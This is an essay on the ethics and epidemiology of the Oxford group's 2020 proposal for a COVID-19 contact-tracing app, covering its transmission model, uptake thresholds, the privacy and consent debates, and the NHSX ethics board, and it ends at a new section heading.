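# The Ethox Centre and the Ethics of Digital Contact Tracing during COVID-19

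## What did the Oxford group propose, and why did it expect an app to work?

Contact tracing is a long-established way of controlling infectious disease. Health workers identify an infected person, ask whom that person has recently met, and ask those contacts to quarantine. Digital contact tracing uses a mobile phone app to do most of this work. The app records proximity events, which Parker, Fraser and colleagues (2020) define in *Ethics of instantaneous contact tracing using mobile phone apps* as occasions when two phones were close enough, for long enough, for the risk of infection to be high. When a user tests positive, the app automatically alerts the other users in that person's recorded proximity events.

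In March 2020 a University of Oxford group argued that a contact-tracing app could bring COVID-19 under control without keeping whole populations at home. Christophe Fraser and David Bonsall led the work. Fraser, a mathematical modeller at the university's Big Data Institute, had worked on SARS, Ebola, H1N1 influenza and HIV. Bonsall was a researcher and hospital clinician. Their ethicist was Michael Parker, director of the Ethox Centre, a bioethics research centre in Oxford's Nuffield Department of Population Health.

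Fraser's team had spent the preceding years simulating sexual networks for an HIV trial in Zambia and turned to epidemic data from China in January 2020, according to the University of Oxford case study *Controlling the COVID-19 pandemic with mobile phone contact tracing*. Servick (2020) reported in *Cellphone tracking could help stem the spread of coronavirus* that two postdoctoral researchers in the laboratory had relatives in China who relied on an app to learn which places they could safely visit and when. This led the group to ask what it would do if it built its own app.

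### The papers and the changing design

Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) posted the first paper, *Quantifying dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, as a preprint on 12 March. It presented a purely epidemiological model, and its abstract left ethics and implementation for separate treatment. Parker was not among its seven authors. The British government had already seen the work. Kendall (2026), one of the seven, recalls that the government was assembling a team to build an app by 7 March.

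Parker's name first appears on the companion paper of 16 March, *Sustainable containment of COVID-19 using smartphones in China*, in which Bonsall, Parker and Fraser (2020) asked how other countries might adapt the Chinese example. A passage apparently from this paper, which jmason (2020) reproduced on a blog on 17 March, describes the aim as a "broadly acceptable version" of the Alipay Health Code, a Chinese phone system then in use in more than 200 cities. In the companion paper's design, the app would find a user's contacts by comparing GPS positions with those of other users, and people would also scan QR codes displayed in busy public places.

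The two lines of work came together on 31 March, when *Science* published *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020). The paper includes a short list of ethical requirements as well as the model. Parker was now an author, and the contribution statement credits him with ethical analysis and original drafting, both shared with Fraser, Bonsall and others, and with raising funds alongside Fraser.

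By this time the group was moving away from GPS. Earlier in March Bonsall had told Defense One's *Will An App Tell You Who Will Give You COVID-19?* (2020) that the team working on the British app was considering both GPS and Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between nearby devices. Accounts of the *Science* article as first released differ. BBC News' *Coronavirus* described GPS tracking supplemented by QR codes and Bluetooth, while Computer Weekly's *Coronavirus* said the article mentioned GPS and QR codes but not Bluetooth. Yet the Big Data Institute's press release about the same article quoted Bonsall as saying that the app did not need to track anyone's location and would use low-energy Bluetooth. The final journal text, which includes case counts up to 23 April, describes only Bluetooth.

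The choice of sensor did not alter the mathematics, because the model takes the chance of detecting a contact as an input, whichever sensor is used. It did alter what the app would collect about its users, since GPS records where people have been, whereas Bluetooth can record only which phones were near each other.

In the final version, user A feels ill and requests a test through the app. A positive result goes to a central server, which immediately alerts everyone whose phone was recently close to A's. The app advises A to isolate and the contacts to quarantine, without telling the contacts who was infected. Ferretti and colleagues suggested that health officials could tighten the rules if cases rose, for instance by quarantining whole households or the contacts of contacts, and could override the algorithm where they had better evidence. The app might also take requests for food and medicine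 from people in isolation.

### How the model works

The argument for the proposal depends on timing. Its central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of people one case infects. R0 is the value of R without immunity or control measures. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1.

Ferretti and colleagues began with the speed of the early epidemic in China, where the growth in deaths implied a growth rate *r* of 0.14 per day, or a doubling every 5.0 days. They then estimated the generation time, the interval between a person's infection and that person infecting someone else. People rarely know exactly when they caught a virus, so the researchers selected 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other and both had known dates of first symptoms. The pairs came from mainland China, Hong Kong, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. The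 researchers inferred a mean generation time of 5.0 days, with a standard deviation of 1.9 days, from the symptom dates, the periods of possible exposure and a published estimate of the incubation period (median 5.2 days).

Growth rate and generation time together fix R0. If *w*(τ) is the distribution of generation times, with τ the number of days since infection, then

R0 = 1 / ∫ e^(−rτ) w(τ) dτ

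Cases double every five days and a generation lasts five days, so each case must produce about two more. The full calculation gives an R0 of 2.0, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 2.5.

The Oxford group then divided those two infections among four routes: people who have symptoms, people who will develop them later, people who never do, and contaminated surroundings. Infectiousness over the course of an infection forms a curve, the area under the curve is R0, and each route accounts for part of that area.

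| Route | Infections per case (range) | Share of R0 | Range of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presymptomatic | 0.9 (0.2–1.1) | 46% | 11–58% |
| Symptomatic | 0.8 (0.2–1.1) | 38% | 9–49% |
| Environmental | 0.2 (0.0–1.3) | 10% | 2–56% |
| Asymptomatic | 0.1 (0.0–1.2) | 6% | 0–57% |

(The presymptomatic share is 46% in the article's summary and 47% in its results table. The summary also swaps the last two shares; the order here is that of the results table.)

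The individual shares are much less certain than the total. The authors set the environmental share at 10%, based on anecdotal evidence that detailed tracing usually leads to a close contact. For the asymptomatic share, they assumed that 40% of infected people never develop symptoms, a figure from media reports about the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship, and that these people are a tenth as infectious as others. They called both estimates speculative.

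The presymptomatic share has better support, though the estimates vary. Based on the 40 pairs alone, 37% of direct transmission from people who develop symptoms happens before the symptoms begin. The full model's estimate is 55%, and the ranges around the two estimates overlap. Data from Wuhan also supported presymptomatic spread, since 200 of 240 early patients with no link to a wet market could recall no contact with anyone who had respiratory symptoms. Other groups' estimates of the presymptomatic share ranged from 44% to 62%. In March 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that such spread might occur but did not think it was the main route, a view Defense One reported alongside the group's figure.

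One possible bias would strengthen the group's case. Investigators may find a pair more easily if the first person was already ill when the two met. Ferretti and colleagues note in their supplement that the sample would then contain too few presymptomatic infections, and the true generation time would be shorter than five days.

If the central figures are right, isolating people with symptoms cannot be enough. Presymptomatic transmission yields 0.9 infections per case, and asymptomatic transmission adds 0.1. Perfectly isolating every patient as soon as symptoms appeared would therefore leave R at about 1, before counting any infections from contaminated surfaces. Presymptomatic transmission of SARS was almost zero, so the methods that had worked against it could not simply be reused for COVID-19.

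### Why three days is too long

To stop the epidemic, health services would also have to reach contacts, and reach them early. The model gives isolation a success rate ε_I and tracing a success rate ε_T, each between 0 and 1. Let *s*(τ) be the share of infected people who have developed symptoms τ days after infection. Isolation multiplies a person's infectiousness by 1 − ε_I s(τ). Tracing multiplies a contact's infectiousness by

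1 − ε_T × [s(ρ + τ) − s(ρ)] / [1 − s(ρ)]

Here τ is the number of days since the contact caught the virus, and ρ is how long the source had been infected when they passed it on. The fraction is the probability that the source, who had no symptoms at the time of transmission, has since developed them and so triggered tracing. Replacing *s*(τ) with *s*(τ − Δ) models a delay of Δ days by treating every patient as if they had fallen ill Δ days later than they did.

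According to Kendall's summary of the results, successfully isolating about half of cases and half of their contacts with no delay stops the epidemic from growing. With a three-day delay, which the group took as typical of manual tracing, no combination of success rates would stop growth, even if every contact of every case were found.

An illustrative calculation from the published generation-time curve shows the effect of a three-day delay. When someone falls ill 5.2 days after infection, about 46% of the infections they would directly cause are still to come, and immediate isolation can prevent them. Three days later, only about 6% remain. A contact whom that person infected the day before falling ill will have caused less than 1% of their own onward infections if quarantined when the source's symptoms begin, but about 31% if quarantined three days later. Fraser told Servick that manual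 tracers, however many there were, would always find the virus "one or two generations ahead".

An app alone, however, does not turn the three-day case into the instant one. The three-day scenario counts from the first symptom and delays both the tracing of contacts and the patient's isolation, which can begin early without an app. The app removes only the delay between a confirmed diagnosis and the alert, so the wait for a test result remains. Ferretti and colleagues recognised this, and pointed out that faster testing would shorten the wait and that accepting a diagnosis from symptoms alone could eliminate it. Britain was then carrying out about 11,000 tests a day, BBC News reported, so many users with mild symptoms would have had no result to trigger an alert. In April, the University of Oxford's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020) reported that,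 in the group's later simulations, even one day's delay after symptoms could make the difference between control and resurgence.

### How many people would have to use it

Speed is of little use if the app misses most contacts. Ferretti and colleagues gave a formula for the success rate of tracing:

ε_T = (uptake)² × (chance of detecting an infectious contact) × (reduction in infectiousness after an alert)

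Uptake here means the share of the whole population using the app. It is squared because both people in an encounter need the app. If 60% of the population has it, the chance that both people in a random encounter have it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

If, for illustration, the app detects 80% of infectious contacts between users and an alert cuts a contact's infectiousness by 75%, the success rate at 60% uptake is 0.36 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 0.22. At 80% uptake it is 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 0.38, so a third more users gives nearly 80% more tracing. Under the same assumptions, the app would need about 91% uptake to trace half of all contacts on its own, the level in Kendall's example.

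That is a demanding figure, and it is in tension with Bonsall's assurance, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford University infectious disease experts provide evidence for a coronavirus mobile app* (2020), that not everybody had to use the app for it to work. He was right, though, that partial uptake would help. Isolating more than half of cases lowers the amount of tracing needed, as does any other measure that reduces R, and manual tracers can find some of the contacts an app misses. Squaring uptake also assumes that users and non-users mix evenly. Parker and colleagues expected the effects of uptake to be mostly local, so a person whose close contacts also had the app would benefit considerably even if national uptake was low.

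A larger difficulty, which the authors acknowledged, was that they had calibrated the model on early growth in China, while the epidemic in Western Europe seemed to be growing faster. If that reflected a higher R0, isolation and tracing alone could succeed only with near-universal use of the app and near-perfect compliance, which they considered implausible. They wanted the app to work alongside physical distancing, hygiene and decontamination. However, the model may underestimate the app's effect, because it traces the contacts of a case but does not continue the chain when one of those contacts turns out to be infected. In practice an app would alert that person's contacts too, and the benefit could be considerable.

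The *Science* article cites China and South Korea as countries that had suppressed the epidemic and were using phone apps. Daily cases in South Korea had fallen from 909 to 8. But both countries had also done many other things, so their experience could not establish whether an app would work.

### The DELVE objection

The first outside response came from Steven Riley, an infectious disease specialist at Imperial College London, who called the app "a great idea, backed up by careful science" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to modelling study*, though he expected some loss of privacy. On 27 May, DELVE, a research group convened by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a less favourable assessment, *Test, Trace, Isolate* (2020). DELVE agreed with the Oxford group that speed was essential to tracing but disagreed about how much tracing could add.

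In DELVE's simulations, isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their households stopped around 45% of the infections that distancing had not already prevented. Tracing contacts outside the household stopped only about another 10%, with a range of 5% to 15% across the scenarios. Cutting the time for testing and tracing from five days to three made this tracing 60% more effective, but the absolute gain was still small. The app had only a minor effect in DELVE's main scenario.

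Oxford and DELVE disagree partly because they count household contacts differently. The Oxford model has one success rate for tracing all contacts, at home or elsewhere, while DELVE counts the household separately and first. This is a fair point against the app, since people already know who they live with. DELVE's result for the app itself is less damaging than it looks, because its main scenario assumed that human tracers would try to reach every contact anyway and would take only one day. DELVE called that optimistic. Between January and March, British tracers had needed two days on average, after a three-day wait for the test, and by then half of the onward infections from an average contact had already happened. An instant alert is more useful when tracers are slow. A 10% cut also matters when R is close to 1, since it would lower an R of 1.1 to 0.99.

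DELVE's figures count more strongly against skipping the test. Coughs and fevers are common, so tracing on symptoms alone could mean finding up to a million contacts a day, more than 80% of them contacts of people who did not have COVID-19. The only way to eliminate the delay would therefore send very large numbers of people into quarantine unnecessarily, which the app was supposed to avoid.

The result also depended heavily on whether people complied. With moderate distancing and tracing after a positive test, R was 1.9 if half the population reported symptoms and isolated when told to, and 1.4 if 80% did. DELVE thought people might not comply because they feared losing earnings or putting friends and colleagues into quarantine, or worried about what would happen to their data.

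## Under what conditions did Parker and his colleagues think the app ethical?

The Oxford group attached ethical conditions to the app from the start. In the *Science* article of 31 March, Ferretti and colleagues gave eight requirements that an app would probably have to meet to be ethical and to command the public's trust:

1. An inclusive and transparent advisory board, with members of the public on it, oversees the app.
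2. Those responsible agree and publish the ethical principles that will guide it.
3. People have guarantees of fair access and fair treatment.
4. The algorithm is transparent and open to audit.
5. The programme includes evaluation and research, to help manage future major outbreaks.
6. Careful oversight and effective protections cover the uses of data.
7. Countries share what they learn, especially with low- and middle-income countries.
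8. The app imposes as little as possible, and three moral values guide decisions: equal moral respect, fairness and the importance of reducing suffering.

The list does not include consent or deletion of the data. Choice comes up only in the sentences that follow, where Parker and his colleagues wrote that people should be "democratically entitled to decide whether to adopt this platform", which could mean each person's decision or a whole country's. They also thought coercive surveillance unnecessary, because the app could suppress the epidemic even if only part of the population used it. That is a practical reason for leaving people free to refuse, and it is weaker if partial uptake is not enough. They conceded in the same article that partial uptake might not be enough in Western Europe.

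Parker set out the argument more fully in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on 4 May, with Fraser, Bonsall and their colleague Lucie Abeler-Dörner. They discussed consent at much greater length and made a bolder claim, that introducing an app may be a duty.

### The argument from lockdown

About a third of the world's population was under lockdown when Parker and colleagues wrote. They argued that each restriction needs its own justification, even in an emergency. A blanket lockdown confines everyone, including people who are immune and people who have not met anyone infected, so a government can justify it only while it has no reliable way of telling who is likely to spread the virus. Rapid tracing combined with accurate testing might provide one. The government could then go on restricting people at high risk, but it would have no good reason to restrict those it reliably knew to be safe.

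Parker and colleagues concluded that such an app would weaken the case for blanket lockdowns. They added that because lockdowns do serious and lasting harm, developing and introducing the app as part of a wider package of measures is acceptable and, "where feasible", obligatory. This duty would fall on governments and health services, not on phone owners.

The argument depends on an app being able to show who is safe, which is harder than lowering R. Fraser implied that an app could do this in Oxford University's press release of 2 April, *Controlling coronavirus using a mobile app to trace close proximity contacts*, where he said that people who know they have not been in contact with anyone infected "can leave home safely". An app cannot give them that knowledge, because even if 60% of the population used it, roughly 40% of a user's encounters could never lead to an alert. In *Ethical guidelines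 for COVID-19 tracing apps*, Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020) warned that missed cases could give people a false sense of safety, and pointed out that Bluetooth may register two people as close when there is a wall between them.

No one had yet shown that an app would work outside a model, so Lucivero, Hallowell and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Contact Tracing Apps*, wanted governments to treat apps as a social experiment. As in a clinical trial, the experiment would have independent monitoring, protection for the volunteers and clear legal responsibility if something went wrong, and the government would end it if the app failed or did more harm than good. Several members of this group worked at Ethox, Parker's own centre.

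Klenk and Duijf (2020), in *Ethics of digital contact tracing and COVID-19*, similarly compared apps with vaccines, which have to pass elaborate tests that nobody had devised for apps. They also rejected the reply that an app, like face masks, was worth trying on weak evidence. They argued that a useless mask does little harm, whereas the risks of a tracing app were largely unknown. The duty Parker and colleagues describe holds only where an app is feasible, so these objections do not refute it, but they do suggest that in May 2020 the duty was at most to develop an app and test it.

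Parker and colleagues said the app would also depend on reliable tests that people could easily get, support for those who isolated, and protection for their jobs. The Oxford group had run simulations for NHSX, the joint unit of NHS England and the UK health department that was developing the British app. According to Klenk and Duijf, the scenario that kept the fewest people in quarantine needed about 100,000 tests a day in a country like the UK, roughly nine times as many as Britain was doing when the *Science* article appeared. The argument for a duty would not support an app that a government launched without these services.

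The remaining premise is that the app replaces lockdown, so that people give up some privacy but regain their freedom of movement. If the app only accompanies lockdown, they lose some of both. Klenk and Duijf concluded from the same simulations that 30–50% of the population would still be in quarantine, even in scenarios where the app prevented a public health catastrophe. That is much better than confining nearly everyone, and it fits the paper's modest prediction that "some (likely many)" people could return to their lives sooner. But White and van Basshuysen (2021) observed in *Without a trace* that much of Europe was going back into some form of lockdown at the end of October 2020, even though many countries had apps by then.

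An app used alongside lockdown may still be worth having if it prevents infections, but it must then be justified by what it adds to other measures. Parker and colleagues left that comparison to a fuller analysis. They noted that, of the options under discussion, only contact tracing was meant to prevent transmission while keeping the number of people in quarantine low. Manual tracing has the same purpose, so the reason to prefer an app is its speed. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute still found inadequate evidence on how apps compared with non-digital measures (*Answers in the App Store?*).

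### Privacy and liberty

To show how much privacy people might reasonably give up, Parker and colleagues imagined a scale from 0 to 100. Person A, at 0, would give up no privacy for any goal, while Person Z, at 100, would give up all of it for any reason. They rejected both positions. They expected few people to share Person A's view in a pandemic of this size, and they thought Person Z's view was also ethically problematic because even an intrusion that saves lives needs limits.

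Between these extremes, they would allow an infringement of privacy only if there is a clear case that it is necessary or significantly more effective than the alternatives. They then ask for four safeguards:

- the effect on privacy is as small as possible;
- standards of data security, protection and oversight are high;
- the operators are open about both the proposed and the actual uses of data;
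- there are other protections, for example against discrimination.

The justification must also set limits on scope and duration, since people may worry less about their privacy during the epidemic than about whether they will get it back afterwards. Parker and his colleagues applied their reasoning to seasonal influenza, which also kills very large numbers of people. Because a reasonably effective influenza vaccine is available each year, they thought an app for influenza might not be justified unless it was less harmful or more effective than vaccination.

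The scale is of little use, because it rules out only two positions that hardly anyone holds, and Person A could be right despite being in a minority. The test is more useful, and Morley and colleagues developed a similar one in more detail. They wrote that an app must be necessary, proportionate, scientifically valid and limited in time, principles they took from human rights law. They turned these into 16 questions, such as whether users can erase their data and whether there is a process for shutting the app down. They accepted that perhaps no app would satisfy all 16 in practice. They were stricter than Parker and colleagues about what happens after launch, because they held that an app that fails "becomes unnecessary, and thus unethical", and that an independent body should decide when to improve or withdraw it.

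Parker and colleagues saw a conflict between privacy and liberty, since an app would intrude on privacy and a lockdown restricts liberty. They asked whether privacy alone could justify a government in confining everyone, including people who pose no risk to others. They thought the answer depended on how intrusive the app was, but they saw a strong initial case for it. The app could free people from lockdown and give them the information they needed to act responsibly, for instance by isolating when they might be infectious. Both are gains in autonomy, though the first depends on the app replacing lockdown.

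Lanzing (2020), in *Contact tracing apps*, objected to treating privacy as a personal possession that people can trade for health. She argued that privacy also protects a free society from manipulation by governments, employers and technology companies, so defending it can be an act of solidarity. She added that data about one person reveals things about others. This is a weakness in the example of Person A and Person Z, because a proximity event records two people, so Person Z cannot give up all privacy without giving up some of Person A's.

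White and van Basshuysen (2021) made the opposite complaint in *Privacy versus Public Health?*, arguing that privacy had received too much weight. They considered ineffective tracing an ethical risk too, since people die and economies suffer when an app fails to contain the virus. Other things being equal, they argued, people should accept more risk to privacy if an app is more likely to work. They borrowed a distinction from safety engineering between a building made of fireproof materials, which is inherently safe, and one that could burn and needs a sprinkler system, which might fail. Sprinklers can still be the better choice if the safer design would defeat the building's purpose. In the same way, they thought, laws and audits could make it acceptable to hold some data centrally. Whether to do so was the main dispute over the British app.

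White and van Basshuysen's principle, like Parker and colleagues' test, ties the acceptable intrusion to the benefit. An app that is unlikely to help much can therefore justify very little loss of privacy. White and van Basshuysen's own case for a faster, centralised app relied on modelling, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet put such a system into practice.

### Consent, incentives and entry to venues

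Parker was firmer about consent in University of Oxford press releases than in the paper. On 17 March, he included "proceeding on the basis of individual consent" among the high ethical standards that any coronavirus app required. On 2 April, he said that the app "should be opt-in". The May paper describes voluntary downloading with significant uptake as the ideal situation, which makes it a preference rather than a condition.

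Parker and his colleagues thought the ideal achievable, partly because people would want to leave lockdown sooner, protect others and lower their own risk. In a survey by the group's collaborators, 74% of respondents said they would definitely or probably install such an app. The authors also believed that uptake below 50% would still make an important difference alongside other measures, but they didn't say whether they meant 50% of everyone or of phone owners.

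If too few people joined, Parker and colleagues were willing to consider incentives such as free phone credit or a donation to a charity of the user's choice, but they first wanted evidence that higher uptake would release many people from an avoidable lockdown. People can refuse incentives this small without losing much.

Parker and his colleagues wrote that, until there was a vaccine, people who ran care homes, cafés or restaurants might reasonably be seen as obliged to admit only those who could show that they were low-risk. They saw this as a further incentive for individuals to act responsibly, and as a reason to expect high uptake of the app.

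Ferretti and colleagues had described the Chinese app as not compulsory but required for moving between quarters, entering public spaces and using public transport. Lucivero and colleagues thought such restrictions would make an app compulsory in practice for anyone who wanted to remain a functioning member of society. They suggested that open compulsion might even be more acceptable because it would be more transparent, though it would still be unfair to people who could not get the technology. Lanzing called the problem "societal coercion" and wanted governments to stop employers, restaurants and schools from demanding the app. One of Morley and colleagues' 16 questions counts against an app if people need it as a passport to return to work or claim benefits.

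Ranisch, Nijsingh and colleagues (2020), in *Digital contact tracing and exposure notification*, offered a more practical dividing line. They accepted some fairly strong incentives, but not penalties so severe that the app became compulsory in practice, such as cutting people off from essential infrastructure. On this view, a café may be able to require the app for entry because customers can eat elsewhere, but the same rule on a bus or at work leaves people no real choice. Care homes are a harder case because residents are very vulnerable and relatives have strong reasons to visit. Accepting a recent negative test instead would protect residents without forcing visitors to use the app. Parker and colleagues' wording allows this, because they ask for evidence of low risk, not for the app itself.

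The app would be poor evidence that someone is at low risk, since it misses encounters with non-users. Making entry depend on the app might also encourage people to leave their phones at home at other times to avoid alerts.

People may have a moral duty to use an app even if nobody has the right to enforce it. Schaefer and Ballantyne (2020) argued for such a duty in *Downloading COVID-19 contact tracing apps is a moral obligation*, which appeared on the same day as Parker and colleagues' paper and thanked Parker for his advice. They appealed first to beneficence, the obligation to help others when the benefit is large and the risk to oneself is small, as when a passer-by can save a child drowning in a pond. They also appealed to reciprocity towards health workers, who were taking much greater risks on everyone's behalf. They argued that if these principles can support a duty to keep one's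 distance, the duty to use an app is even stronger, because an app is less of a burden.

That last step needs more support, because the strength of a duty to help depends on how much good the action does as well as how much it burdens the helper. Distancing might prevent far more infections than one more download, and Schaefer and Ballantyne admitted that the benefit of a single download was difficult to calculate. Unlike someone who rescues the child in the pond, an app user helps nobody unless others have the app too.

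### Trust that the app deserves

Without compulsion, an app needs people to trust it. Parker and colleagues insisted that this trust be well-founded: people should trust the app and its operators because they deserve it. A successful advertising campaign would not be enough. The conditions would vary between countries, but in a democracy they were likely to include:

- effective and accountable oversight, perhaps by an ethics body that includes members of the public;
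- ethical principles published at the outset;
- an algorithm that outsiders can audit and that is easy to explain;
- the highest possible data security;
- effective protections around the ownership and use of data.

Ranisch and colleagues adopted the idea and added that well-founded trust is a sign that people are making their own choice. They also noted that people are more likely to use an app if they believe it works, but it can work only if many people use it, so widespread doubt could cause the failure that doubters expect. A government might be tempted to respond by promising too much. Lucivero and colleagues opposed this, and wanted politicians to admit what nobody yet knew about apps instead of presenting them as an easy way out of lockdown. Their advice follows from Parker and colleagues' standard, since trust based on exaggerated claims is not well-founded.

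### Who would benefit and who would stay at home

Parker and colleagues identified three ways an app could be unfair. The technology itself might be biased, perhaps because of biased data; officials or others might use it in a biased way; and some people might have no access to it. They wanted a "clear, actionable and ambitious plan" for dealing with these problems, though they did not expect anyone to correct every structural injustice during a pandemic.

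Access was the most obvious difficulty. Around a fifth of UK adults did not use a smartphone, according to Morley and colleagues. Schaefer and Ballantyne (2022), in *Ethics of digital contact tracing wearables*, later argued that unequal access reduces the benefit to society and makes existing inequalities worse. Parker and colleagues recognised that incentives could add to the unfairness, because people without a suitable phone could not claim them.

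Even if everyone had a phone, the app would benefit some people more than others. Klenk and Duijf compared someone working from home in the suburbs with a waiter who travels to central London on the Underground. Once the app allows the lockdown to end, the home worker can go to restaurants again, while the waiter meets many more people and is more likely to receive an alert. People also tend to mix with others in a similar position, so an alert may send much of a low-paid worker's social circle into quarantine. The waiter is no worse off than under a full lockdown, but the home worker gains much more. Fairness therefore requires sick pay and job protection, which are also a means of getting people to comply.

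Hendl, Chung and Wild (2020), in *Pandemic Surveillance and Racialized Subpopulations*, were more concerned about what the authorities might do with the information. Police in several European countries had cordoned off whole Roma neighbourhoods instead of quarantining infected individuals, and most of the people arrested over social distancing in New York City had been Black or Hispanic. Precise data on outbreaks could make such treatment easier. For similar reasons, Schaefer and Ballantyne placed the duty to download mainly on people who were not marginalised. They left open whether marginalised groups had the same duty, because they faced greater privacy risks but also stood to gain more from controlling the disease.

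### Whether to delete the data

A legally enforceable promise to delete the app and its data after the epidemic might persuade more people to join. Parker and colleagues thought a government should consider making this promise if it was essential for sufficient uptake, but they did not think deletion was automatically the right choice. The pandemic had shown how badly prepared the world was, including in its epidemiological modelling, and records of proximity events could help researchers improve their models and find out which measures had worked. Deleting these records might therefore harm future generations, to whom Parker and colleagues believed people also had responsibilities. The fifth requirement in the *Science* article, on research and evaluation, is consistent with this view.

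Morley and colleagues took the opposite view. In their framework, users can erase their data whenever they like, and all data is deleted when the app ends. The disagreement is partly about whose interests count, since present users can take part in the decision but future patients cannot. Parker and colleagues accepted that keeping the data would require clear and enforceable rules on security, oversight and ownership.

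Bonsall had mentioned a possible compromise in the April press release, where he said that users might choose to share additional data with health services. Asking for this consent separately would let research continue without making it a condition of using the app, although one user cannot consent for the other person in a proximity event. A government would also have to decide before launch whether to keep data for research. If it promised to delete the data and then kept it for research, however valuable, the public's trust would no longer be well-founded.

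## What became of these arguments in the NHSX app?

From the start, the Oxford group had access to the people building the British app. Fraser (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser*, told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry that his team had the idea on 3 March 2020 and approached Parker because it raised substantial ethical questions. On 7 March, Fraser, Bonsall and Parker met the leaders of NHSX in London for about two hours. At the end, NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, told them that NHSX would seek approval to develop an app quickly. The group soon became NHSX's academic advisers, with Parker leading on ethics.

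Parker also became an ethics adviser to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. *The ethics of instantaneous contract tracing using mobile phone apps* (2020) was a paper for SAGE's meeting on 9 April, but the government's page for it states that participants did not consider or discuss it. The page attributes the paper only to "academics", but its title, including the misprint "contract", almost exactly matches that of a draft the Oxford group cited as its own. Any influence Parker had on the app therefore probably came through NHSX, although Fraser does not credit any specific design decision to his advice.

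### The simulated city

*Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert et al., 2020), the group's main scientific advice to NHSX, presented a new set of simulations on 16 April. Parker was one of its 22 authors, but the paper left the ethical arguments to the group's other papers.

The equations in the *Science* article describe an average case. The new model follows individuals in a city of one million people, roughly the area served by one NHS trust, with realistic ages and households. Each day they meet others at home, at work or school, and at random, such as on public transport. A meeting at home is twice as likely to pass on the virus as one elsewhere. When an app user falls ill, the model quarantines the contacts from the past seven days whom the app would have detected.

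Hinch and colleagues also assumed a faster epidemic than the one in China. Cases doubled every 3 to 3.5 days, which gave an R0 of 3.4 or 3.0 instead of 2.0. The city spent 35 days in lockdown, and the app began tracing when the lockdown ended. They compared six policies:

| Scenario | Policy | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No app; people with symptoms isolate with their households | The epidemic returns |
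| 2 | The app alerts direct contacts as soon as a user reports symptoms | Control only if the epidemic grows relatively slowly |
| 3 | As 2, but contacts' households also quarantine | Control even with the fastest growth, but about half as many people in quarantine as under lockdown |
| 4 | As 3, but the whole group is released if nobody develops symptoms within five days | Up to 10 million fewer people in quarantine across the UK |
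| 5 | As 3, but the whole group is released if the first person tests negative | The greatest reduction in quarantine, but many tests needed |
| 6 | The app alerts contacts only after a positive test | More cases and deaths than in 5, even with results in 24 hours |

These simulations produced the best-known figure in the British debate. Hinch and colleagues found that the app could suppress the epidemic if 80% of smartphone users, or 56% of the whole population, had it. Fraser rounded the 56% to "approximately 60% of the population" in the University of Oxford announcement.

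The threshold depended on several favourable assumptions. People over 70 would stay in quarantine after everyone else had left lockdown. The app would register 80% of contacts between users, and everyone who received an alert would quarantine at first. Only 2% would drop out each day, so about three-quarters would complete the full 14 days. One pessimistic assumption was that everyone under 70 would go back to mixing as they had before the pandemic. Even under these assumptions, if the epidemic grew quickly, 56% was enough only if contacts' households quarantined too.

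Even at lower uptake, deaths in the simulations fell roughly in proportion to the number of users. The nonlinear relationship between R and the size of an epidemic roughly offset the squared effect of uptake on tracing.

The simulations favoured acting on symptoms and testing afterwards, and NHSX built its first app to send alerts on reported symptoms. Some of these alerts would be false alarms. Hinch and colleagues assumed that between 0.05% and 0.5% of users would report symptoms each day for reasons unrelated to COVID-19. At 56% uptake in a population of 65 million, a middle value of 0.2% would produce about 73,000 false reports a day, each of which could send several people into quarantine.

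### The Ethics Advisory Board

NHSX set up an Ethics Advisory Board (EAB) under Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law at University College London. Its members included philosophers, two lay members and the head of the campaign group Privacy International. Parker was not a member, but he spoke as a guest at the first meeting, on 2 April, according to the minutes in the EAB's *Report on the work of the Ethics Advisory Group to NHSx* (2020). The brief notes of his talk record him saying that the app could work only if people genuinely trusted it, that communication was therefore very important, and that there was little time for the usual exploration of the issues. The minutes also list him among the staff and advisers at the last meeting, on 9 July.

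On 24 April the board sent the health secretary a letter, Montgomery (2020), in *Key principles for an ethical and effective CV19 contact tracing app*, which gave the app conditional support and set out six principles. Several of them resemble the eight Oxford requirements:

| Principle | What the board asked for | Nearest Oxford requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Enough benefit to citizens or society to justify any harm | Fair access and treatment; minimal imposition |
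| Impact | Good reason to believe that the app will help control the outbreak | Evaluation and research, but no test of effectiveness before launch |
| Security and privacy | As little data as possible, well protected | Oversight and protection of data |
| Accountability | Clear decisions and democratic responsibility for them | An advisory board that includes the public |
| Transparency | Public information about data, code and algorithms | Published principles; an algorithm open to audit |
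| Control | Voluntary use, deletion at any time and separate consent for extra data | None |

The resemblance does not show that Parker shaped the principles. The board said it had adapted them from work on public trust by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that also provided the board's secretariat. The advisory body's version had five headings, and the board separated impact from value at its meeting on 23 April.

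The two lists differ most on effectiveness and choice. Montgomery wrote that it would be unethical to encourage people to download a technically flawed app, and called effectiveness "of overriding importance". The board also held that exploring the technology was an ethical imperative. In May, Parker and his colleagues defended a stronger duty to introduce an app.

Montgomery warned that although alerts based on reported symptoms would be fast, false alarms could cause stress and undermine trust, and missed cases could make people feel safer than they were. The board therefore advised against going ahead without widespread testing. He also warned that the app could worsen inequality for the fifth of adults who did not use a smartphone, so manual tracing had to expand as well. He said that having the app should not give anyone exclusive access to services or freedoms, and that people who could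 not or did not wish to use it should have an alternative. Parker and colleagues were more willing to let cafés and care homes ask visitors for evidence that they were low-risk.

The government replied in May that it was committed to all six principles, but its detailed promises were weaker. The board wanted users to be able to delete their data at any time. The government promised only to tell them if the NHS would keep any data after they deleted the app. It also made no specific promise about access to services.

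### Where to match the contacts

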